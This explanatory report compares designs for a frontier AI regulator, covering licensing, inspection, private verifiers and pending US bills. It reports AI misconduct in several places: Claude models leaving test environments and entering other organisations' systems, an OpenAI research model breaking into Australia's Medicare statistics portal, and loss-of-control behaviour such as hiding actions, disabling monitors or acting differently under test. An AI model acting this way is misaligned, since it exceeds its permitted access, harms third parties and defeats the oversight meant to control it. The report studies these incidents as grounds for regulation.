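# Dedicated government regulators for frontier AI: effectiveness and institutional design

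## What a frontier AI regulator would do, and what exists now

A dedicated regulator for frontier AI would be a public body whose main task is to set and enforce binding rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many countries have such bodies for aviation, nuclear power and medicines. The United States has none for AI, although members of Congress proposed new federal powers over AI developers throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. The European Union's AI Office is close to being one. The United Kingdom has an institute that tests AI models but cannot give orders to their developers. People who agree that the technology is dangerous still disagree about whether a regulator would make it safer. The answer depends largely on what the regulator could order companies to do, who would work there and what it would know.

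### Frontier models and their dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier keeps moving, laws often define it by the amount of computation used in training. California's statute sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25. A developer is a company that trains such models, and only a few do so at the largest scale.

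Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can watch how customers use the model, refuse dangerous requests and shut it down. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on rented hardware and train away its safeguards. So can anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published, and no authority can reliably recall those copies.

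Cyberattack is the danger with the longest record of incidents. A capable model can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, which helps criminals and hostile states. Models have also broken into systems without being asked to. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

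The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide a person with little training through choosing, obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen, which used to need an expert. Testing for this is awkward because a good test needs people who know the dangerous answers, and the results are sensitive.

Loss of control means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and resists correction, for example by hiding what it is doing or disabling the software that monitors it. California's legislators wrote this risk into law. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the statute's phrase about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and puts the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

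The last danger is AI that automates AI research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, capabilities could rise faster than developers or governments can test them. This would happen inside the company, possibly months before any public release, so a regulator that looked only at releases would miss it.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Registration is the mildest power. It requires a developer to tell the authority that it is training, or has trained, a model above the legal threshold. The authority learns which developers and models to examine, but little else. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

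Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or file documents about its models. The most important is usually the safety framework, which states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a test finds one. Once the framework is public, a prosecutor can compare the company's conduct with its promises, so disclosure has some force even where the law lets the company decide what to promise. Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell the authority when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours for those that threaten imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

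An authority with only these powers depends on what the company writes down. Inspection lets officials demand internal records, question staff and visit premises. In its most intensive form, an outside examiner, called an embedded evaluator, works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In testing, examiners work with the model itself, trying to extract instructions for a weapon, giving it a simulated network to attack, or looking for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Their results depend heavily on the access they get. Testing the ordinary product shows the safeguards at work, but examiners need a version that refuses nothing to see what the model could do for somebody who had stolen the weights.

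Inspection and testing let a developer continue unless an official intervenes, whereas approval, also called licensing, requires the developer to wait for the authority's permission. Delay by the authority therefore costs the company money under licensing, while under inspection and testing it means the authority loses its chance to act. Legislators must also decide whether to require approval before training starts, before the company's own staff use the model, or before release. Release is the easiest point to define but the least useful against automated research.

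Recall is the power to order a model off the market. A company can comply within hours if the model runs on its own servers, but the order does little if the company has published the weights.

The power to stop training is the earliest to take effect, but it is hard to use because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Officials would have to judge from the size of the planned training run, the results of earlier models and the company's security. Some legislators want similar powers. A House bill of July 2026 would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

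The ranking is rough because the effectiveness of a power depends on the penalty for noncompliance. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with annual revenues in the tens of billions. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Four kinds of body

Regulators and AI institutes have quite different legal powers, though public debate often conflates them. A regulator can issue binding orders and punish a company that disobeys. An AI institute is also part of government and may have better scientists, but it tests and studies models and cannot issue orders. It sees only what developers agree to show it, and a developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway.

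A self-regulatory organisation is funded by the industry, and makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The name is a little misleading, because the rules are binding on members and so are stricter than a company's promise to police itself.

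A private verifier is a company or nonprofit that the government accredits to check AI developers. Some bills call it an "independent verification organization". It examines a developer against a standard and reports what it finds, much as an accountant audits a company's books. It does not normally write the rules, and the law determines whether its findings have consequences.

These bodies can also work together. A regulator might rely on an institute for its science and on private verifiers for routine checks.

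### Who holds which powers in December 2026

The US federal government has a voluntary testing framework and an institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute is part of the Commerce Department and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that this arrangement could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president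 might bring it more money. In June, a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for an administration to move or abolish the centre.

The testing framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, administers classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer confers with the government about whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners,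 who use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but the final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing", as Tech Policy Press noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That same month, the government went further than its order by restricting Anthropic's most advanced models and asking OpenAI to hold one back.

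The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and by OpenAI's president. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and calls for four layers of control. In Mascellino's summary, the first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. The second is a separate internal team that checks that those controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

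No law backs the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted it as self-regulation in place of a government response. The text allows for later "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. By then Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

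Binding American rules come from three states. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) and New York its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed with S.B. 315 in mid-2026 (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit.

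These laws sit near the bottom of the scale of powers, with Illinois a step higher. Developers must publish a framework, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing American law requires their safety practices to be good enough for the risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends that restraint, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

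The state laws may still affect developers outside the states that passed them. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that there are similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and that the federal government has actively opposed this kind of state regulation. KPMG warns that federal policy may challenge or override the state laws.

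The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill pending in Congress, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from early September, lists no further action. The House was slow with AI bills in general. Committees cleared 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

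Senators discussed a stronger draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published six principles of her own, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). The Senate has no bipartisan counterpart to the FRONTIER Act.

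The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the bodies described here. It is a department of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which otherwise regulates AI largely as a product. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, requiring developers to restrict or recall them, and imposing fines. It does not approve models before release, and the Act gives it no explicit power to halt a training run. The Office is not purely a regulator, because it is also responsible for promoting European AI.

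Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute has no authority over developers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests frontier models, often before release, under agreements with their developers. It can publish its findings and advise ministers.

### Three positions

One camp wants a single government regulator that can set standards, test models and stop the dangerous ones. A second wants an industry-funded organisation or accredited private verifiers to do most of the rule-making and checking, under a government agency's supervision. The third opposes any dedicated regulator and would rely on existing agencies and laws, disclosure, and the developers' own controls.

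## The case for a single government regulator that can stop a model

Developers already have some reason to be careful, because they can expect to be sued for damages if a model does serious harm. Supporters of a government regulator therefore have to explain why the courts are not enough. Their main argument draws on *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), which identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules set in advance control a danger better. These are whether the authorities know as much about the danger as the firms do, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether its victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the firm's ability to pay most favours regulation.

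### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to take care. A firm treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

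Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, to society, which is five times its cost. But a developer that can lose at most $1 trillion saves only 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, in expected damages, so it does better financially by leaving the safeguard out.

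Suppose a firm spends x on care, has assets A, and faces a chance p(x) of an accident that causes harm L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. If A is smaller than L, a firm that is liable for all the harm it causes and cares only about its average return will minimise x + p(x)A instead, because it can't lose more than its assets. Each extra dollar of care is then worth less to the firm than to society, so the firm spends too little.

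Courts can narrow this gap with a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a developer that buys the safeguard avoids liability. If the catastrophe had a 0.5% chance of happening without the safeguard, leaving it out would expose the developer to $5 billion in expected damages, and spending $2 billion would be cheaper. If the chance was below 0.2%, the developer would still leave it out. The rule also requires courts to decide, after the event, which safeguards were reasonable in a field where engineers disagree about them. A regulator needs the same knowledge but can use it before anyone is hurt. Some cases would never reach a court, because victims could not prove which model had helped their attacker.

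Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. In Shavell's model, it works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is. If they cannot, an insured firm takes less care than an uninsured one because its own assets are no longer at stake. A $10 trillion claim would probably also ruin the insurer.

Shavell counted direct safety regulation among the remedies because it can make precautions a condition of carrying on the activity. But the quality of the rules depends on the authority that writes them, and a company that obeys them does not pay for the danger that remains, so it may still do too much of the risky activity. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is sufficient alone and that using both is generally better.

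The theory therefore supports adding regulation to liability, but it does not show that the regulator has to be a new body or that developers should need its approval. One factor in the theory, knowledge, weighs against regulation, because developers understand their models better than officials do. Supporters of a regulator reply that the government should have the power to find out what developers know.

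### Competition, and what only insiders know

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that pays for an expensive safeguard, or holds a model back for more tests, falls behind any rival that does neither. A rule that binds all developers removes that disadvantage.

Anthropic's chief executive has made this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Amodei also believes hiring can have the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, and those companies then take more interest in it. This is one executive's experience, and Amodei does not think the effect is enough. Amodei warned that the "defection of one company" could endanger the public even if every other developer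 behaved well, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

A developer that slows down can give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on stronger ones. American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei wants to combine them with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights.

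Outsiders also tend to find out late when something goes wrong at an AI developer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, the model got the server to run instructions sent through a public reporting page, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It opened public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but it notified Services Australia months after the access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

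In mid-August, OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing past training and tests because of another incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

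For about eight of those twelve weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, and after finding out it took almost four more weeks to tell the government. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about three weeks. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the first eight weeks, and a regulator that can inspect a developer's monitoring could demand that. The model was still in research, so an authority that looked only at finished products would have had no reason to examine it.

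Australian officials were slow as well. They read the email on 11 September, but did not alert the national cyber and signals intelligence agency until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worry in the emails and texts between them. A specialised regulator would at least be an obvious place to send such a warning, although an American one would still have had to pass it on to the Australian government.

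The arguments so far support rules, inspections and reporting duties, which several agencies could share. The reason to also give one body the power to stop a model is that somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. An AI institute that finds a danger can only pass the finding on, whereas a single regulator could act on it and then check other developers' models for the same problem, which the companies might never tell each other about.

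Supporters can add that the US government already stops models. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, called the current practice a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". On this view, Congress would be subjecting an existing power to published standards and court review. Beier and MacCarthy warned that a new law would achieve little if the president could still bypass it with export controls, which the government used to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

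### The 2023 proposal

Most current designs develop ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the worst dangers. A model can acquire abilities that its developer did not expect and does not notice. Users can get around the safeguards on a released model, and copies of the model can spread. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

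Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight should begin during development. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, ways for officials to monitor developers, and ways to make them comply. An authority could punish violations afterwards, or require a licence before a company widely deployed a model and perhaps before it trained one. As precedents for licensing development, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights in the United States, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, which must register and accept inspections.

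They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They also warned that premature rules could become rigid, that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that a regulator without enough experts could come under the industry's influence.

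In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers of AI had become clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had previously campaigned for transparency laws, on the grounds that detailed rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

### Permission to go ahead

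The designs differ most over whether a developer must wait for official permission. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would not require developers to wait. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and bar a developer from releasing such a model unless it takes part. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the model would not have to pass any test, so a developer could release it without breaking this law even the day after receiving an official report of grave dangers.

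The minimum fine for refusing to take part, or for releasing a model anyway, is $1 million a day. That comes to $365 million a year, about 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $36 billion. This casts doubt on the claim in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that the fine is enough to hurt even the largest companies.

The bill makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's record of the bill, *S. 2938*, shows no action since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office contains a similar programme.

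Beier and MacCarthy want every frontier model to need a licence from a government body, after an independent audit against standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. If the government did not respond to the audit within a set time, the model would count as approved. They borrowed this deadline from American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a planned merger and can usually complete it after a waiting period unless officials intervene. The deadline would keep a slow agency from holding up developers, but an agency with too few staff to review audits in time would approve dangerous models by default.

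The campaign group ControlAI would require permission much earlier. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for a licence before any training run above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Companies would need separate licences for applications built on a licensed model and for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre of that size, running continuously, would take more than three years to reach ControlAI's training threshold, so the rule would cover many data centres that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The regulator's board could order dangerous models to be shut down, and the regulator would enforce a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

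ARI's blueprint covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would not need a licence, but each would publish a safety framework covering five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Developers can now weaken their commitments whenever they like, but under the blueprint no revision could reduce the public's protection.

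A company that met the standards could go ahead without asking permission. If a danger arose that the standards did not cover, senior officials named in the law could order the company to stop training a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from the market. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

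A developer applying for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under ARI's emergency power officials have to show that the model is dangerous. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays off the market under licensing but can keep running under ARI's system. This is a serious weakness if tests give ambiguous results or a model behaves differently when it detects a test. ARI partly compensates by requiring developers to write the conditions for stopping into their frameworks in advance. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, work on the model should halt until somebody resolves it. If officials could raise such disputes freely, the arrangement would be close to licensing.

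In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed a five-member commission that could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He left the question of licences open. The commission would ideally be independent of the president, although recent Supreme Court decisions make that difficult. It would generally have to weigh costs against benefits when making rules. For the hypothetical safeguard above, it would count the full $10 billion benefit to society, while the developer counts only $1 billion.

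Amodei's position became stricter during 2026. His June essay proposed oversight modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks. The government could block a model's release. In November he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well, through a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The Medicare breach happened before any release, so officials could have blocked the model only under the November proposal.

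### Who would test the models

Several of the proposals that give the government the final decision would let private organisations do much of the testing.

| Proposal | Does the developer need permission? | Who tests? | Can officials stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | It must join the programme, but has no test to pass | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | No |
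| Beier and MacCarthy | Yes, with automatic approval after a deadline | Approved independent auditors | Not specified |
| ControlAI | Yes, before training | Not specified | Yes |
| Sunstein | Left open | Not specified | Not specified |
| ARI | No | Government at first, accredited verifiers later | Yes |
| Amodei, November | Tests are compulsory and the government can block | Government agencies, licensed outside organisations, or both | Yes |

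ARI has the most detailed plan. It would begin with government examiners because there is no healthy market in private verification yet. One group would test models, and another would continuously examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Both are necessary because a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has not responded, while an inspection can find that the company never ran the test.

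ARI thinks the government can keep enough expertise, but probably not enough people to examine every developer in every area as the industry grows. In a second phase, each developer would therefore face two examinations in each area, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier the developer chose. In the third phase, verifiers would conduct both examinations, and the government would choose the verifier for one of them. Work would pass to verifiers only in areas where officials had certified that there were enough good ones. If that never happened, the government would keep examining developers itself.

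The plan is meant to keep verifiers from becoming too friendly with their clients. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. The government would still do some examinations itself, so it could compare its results with the verifiers'. The government alone would decide whether a developer's framework was good enough and impose penalties. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits, which fits Shavell's finding that liability and regulation work better together. However, ARI would allow several agencies to share these duties, so its plan depends more on keeping final decisions with the government than on having a single regulator.

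A model can also become more dangerous after its examiners have finished. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, called testing before deployment "important" but "not enough" and wanted companies to report harmful incidents as well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no permanent system for such reports. ARI would require prompt incident reports, protect whistleblowers and let either a report or a whistleblower's warning trigger a new examination.

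Both ARI and Amodei add rules for automated AI research. ARI would have developers report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the resulting work a person checks, and report any major change within four business days. Amodei would also restrict the research itself. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the law would moderate the pace of progress across the industry. Regulators could not enforce either limit from published documents. Amodei would require developers to admit embedded evaluators, while ARI would rely on government examiners and required internal records.

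## The case for an industry-funded body or accredited private verifiers

ARI would hand examinations to private verifiers only after the government had built up its own staff of examiners. Other proposals would rely on private staff from the start, because their supporters doubt the government can hire enough good people in time. The general federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. An organisation outside the civil service could offer competitive salaries if the industry paid for them.

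A private body could also change its tests faster. To change a binding rule, a federal agency must usually publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, and a developer may have produced another model by then. Testing is also expensive. Examiners may have to run a model through the same long hacking task hundreds of times to learn how often it succeeds, and CAISI's $10 million a year does not buy much computing power for testing on that scale. Some supporters also want several overseers to compete, because if a single agency uses a bad test, no competitor can show that a better one exists.

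All of these proposals keep the government involved, because an industry association can't stop a member from leaving when its rules become inconvenient. The government would authorise the private bodies and check their work, and in most of the designs it would eventually require developers to work with them.

### An American standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would need enough money to hire leading researchers and run large tests, and most of it would come from the industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis did not say who would appoint them or whether they would hold a majority.

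The body would classify models as frontier models based on their benchmark scores. Most laws use the computing power used in training. Benchmarks would catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but nobody can run them until the model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test for cyberattack and biology skills, signs of deception, and attempts to bypass safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later need secret tests of its own, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer.

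Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rule could cover foreign models and those with published weights, while less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The private body would then have the power to approve models, which is a stronger power than ARI would give a government regulator. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough. Federal supervision would matter here because companies that privately agreed to slow down might break antitrust law.

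The plan leaves open who would decide when the voluntary phase should end, and the companies funding the body might be happy for it to continue. "Up to" 30 days also sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release. Because the review comes just before release, it would not have caught the research model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, all praised Hassabis's version. The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. In July, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal described a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan was meant to please Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that wanted more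 predictable treatment. Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's interventions in June were excessive.

The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but officials had not settled what the tests would be, who would pay or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice in some ways. It knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but its job is to protect investors and it has no special knowledge of pathogens or AI models.

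Officials circulated a draft executive order that summer, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported the delay in late August and said the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models at the same time. An executive order alone would probably not have been enough to make developers join. FINRA's authority over brokers rests on laws passed by Congress, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September calls for outside auditors but does not set up a common body to employ them.

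### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market of private regulators instead of a single body. The government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. For example, it might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and let the regulators work out how manufacturers should meet it. Every company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Regulators that found cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the target would win customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed it.

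Companies might prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark respond that the government must hold every regulator to the same results, so that regulators compete only on how they achieve them. This works if officials can measure the results, as they can with car accidents, but AI catastrophes are too rare to measure this way.

Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. Officials could therefore learn very little from a clean ten-year record about which regulator deserved its licence. They would have to look at near misses, repeat some of the tests and inspect some developers themselves, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

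Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, suggested a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license technically credible private bodies that were independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers every year. The commission could revoke a body's licence if, for example, it ignored violations.

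A developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. In the earlier example, a developer that could lose at most $1 trillion and faced a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe had expected damages of $5 billion. If the danger came from misuse, a certificate could remove all $5 billion in exchange for meeting the standards and paying for an audit.

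Protecting certified developers from lawsuits also gives them less reason to be careful. They would gain nothing financially from a safeguard that the standards did not mention, so gaps in the standards would matter more than they do now. Victims would also bear more of the cost of any harm. ARI's plan avoids this by keeping developers open to lawsuits even after they pass an examination, but it then has to make participation mandatory.

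Ball's bargain is also less useful against loss of control. It protects a developer only from claims about what its customers do, so the developer would remain liable if its own model broke into somebody's computers during a test. Developers would therefore still have an incentive to prevent such accidents, but a company that worries mainly about them would have little reason to join.

### The FRONTIER Act

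Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

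In July the sponsors turned the part about frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The bill sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
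| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier for continuous assessment |

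The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. ARI had complained that no American law requires the verifier's kind of assessment.

The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would cover models that the company used only internally. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time so that the company could not withhold an unfavorable one. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. A new under secretary for AI security would license the verifiers, set minimum standards for safety frameworks and order extra assessments when necessary.

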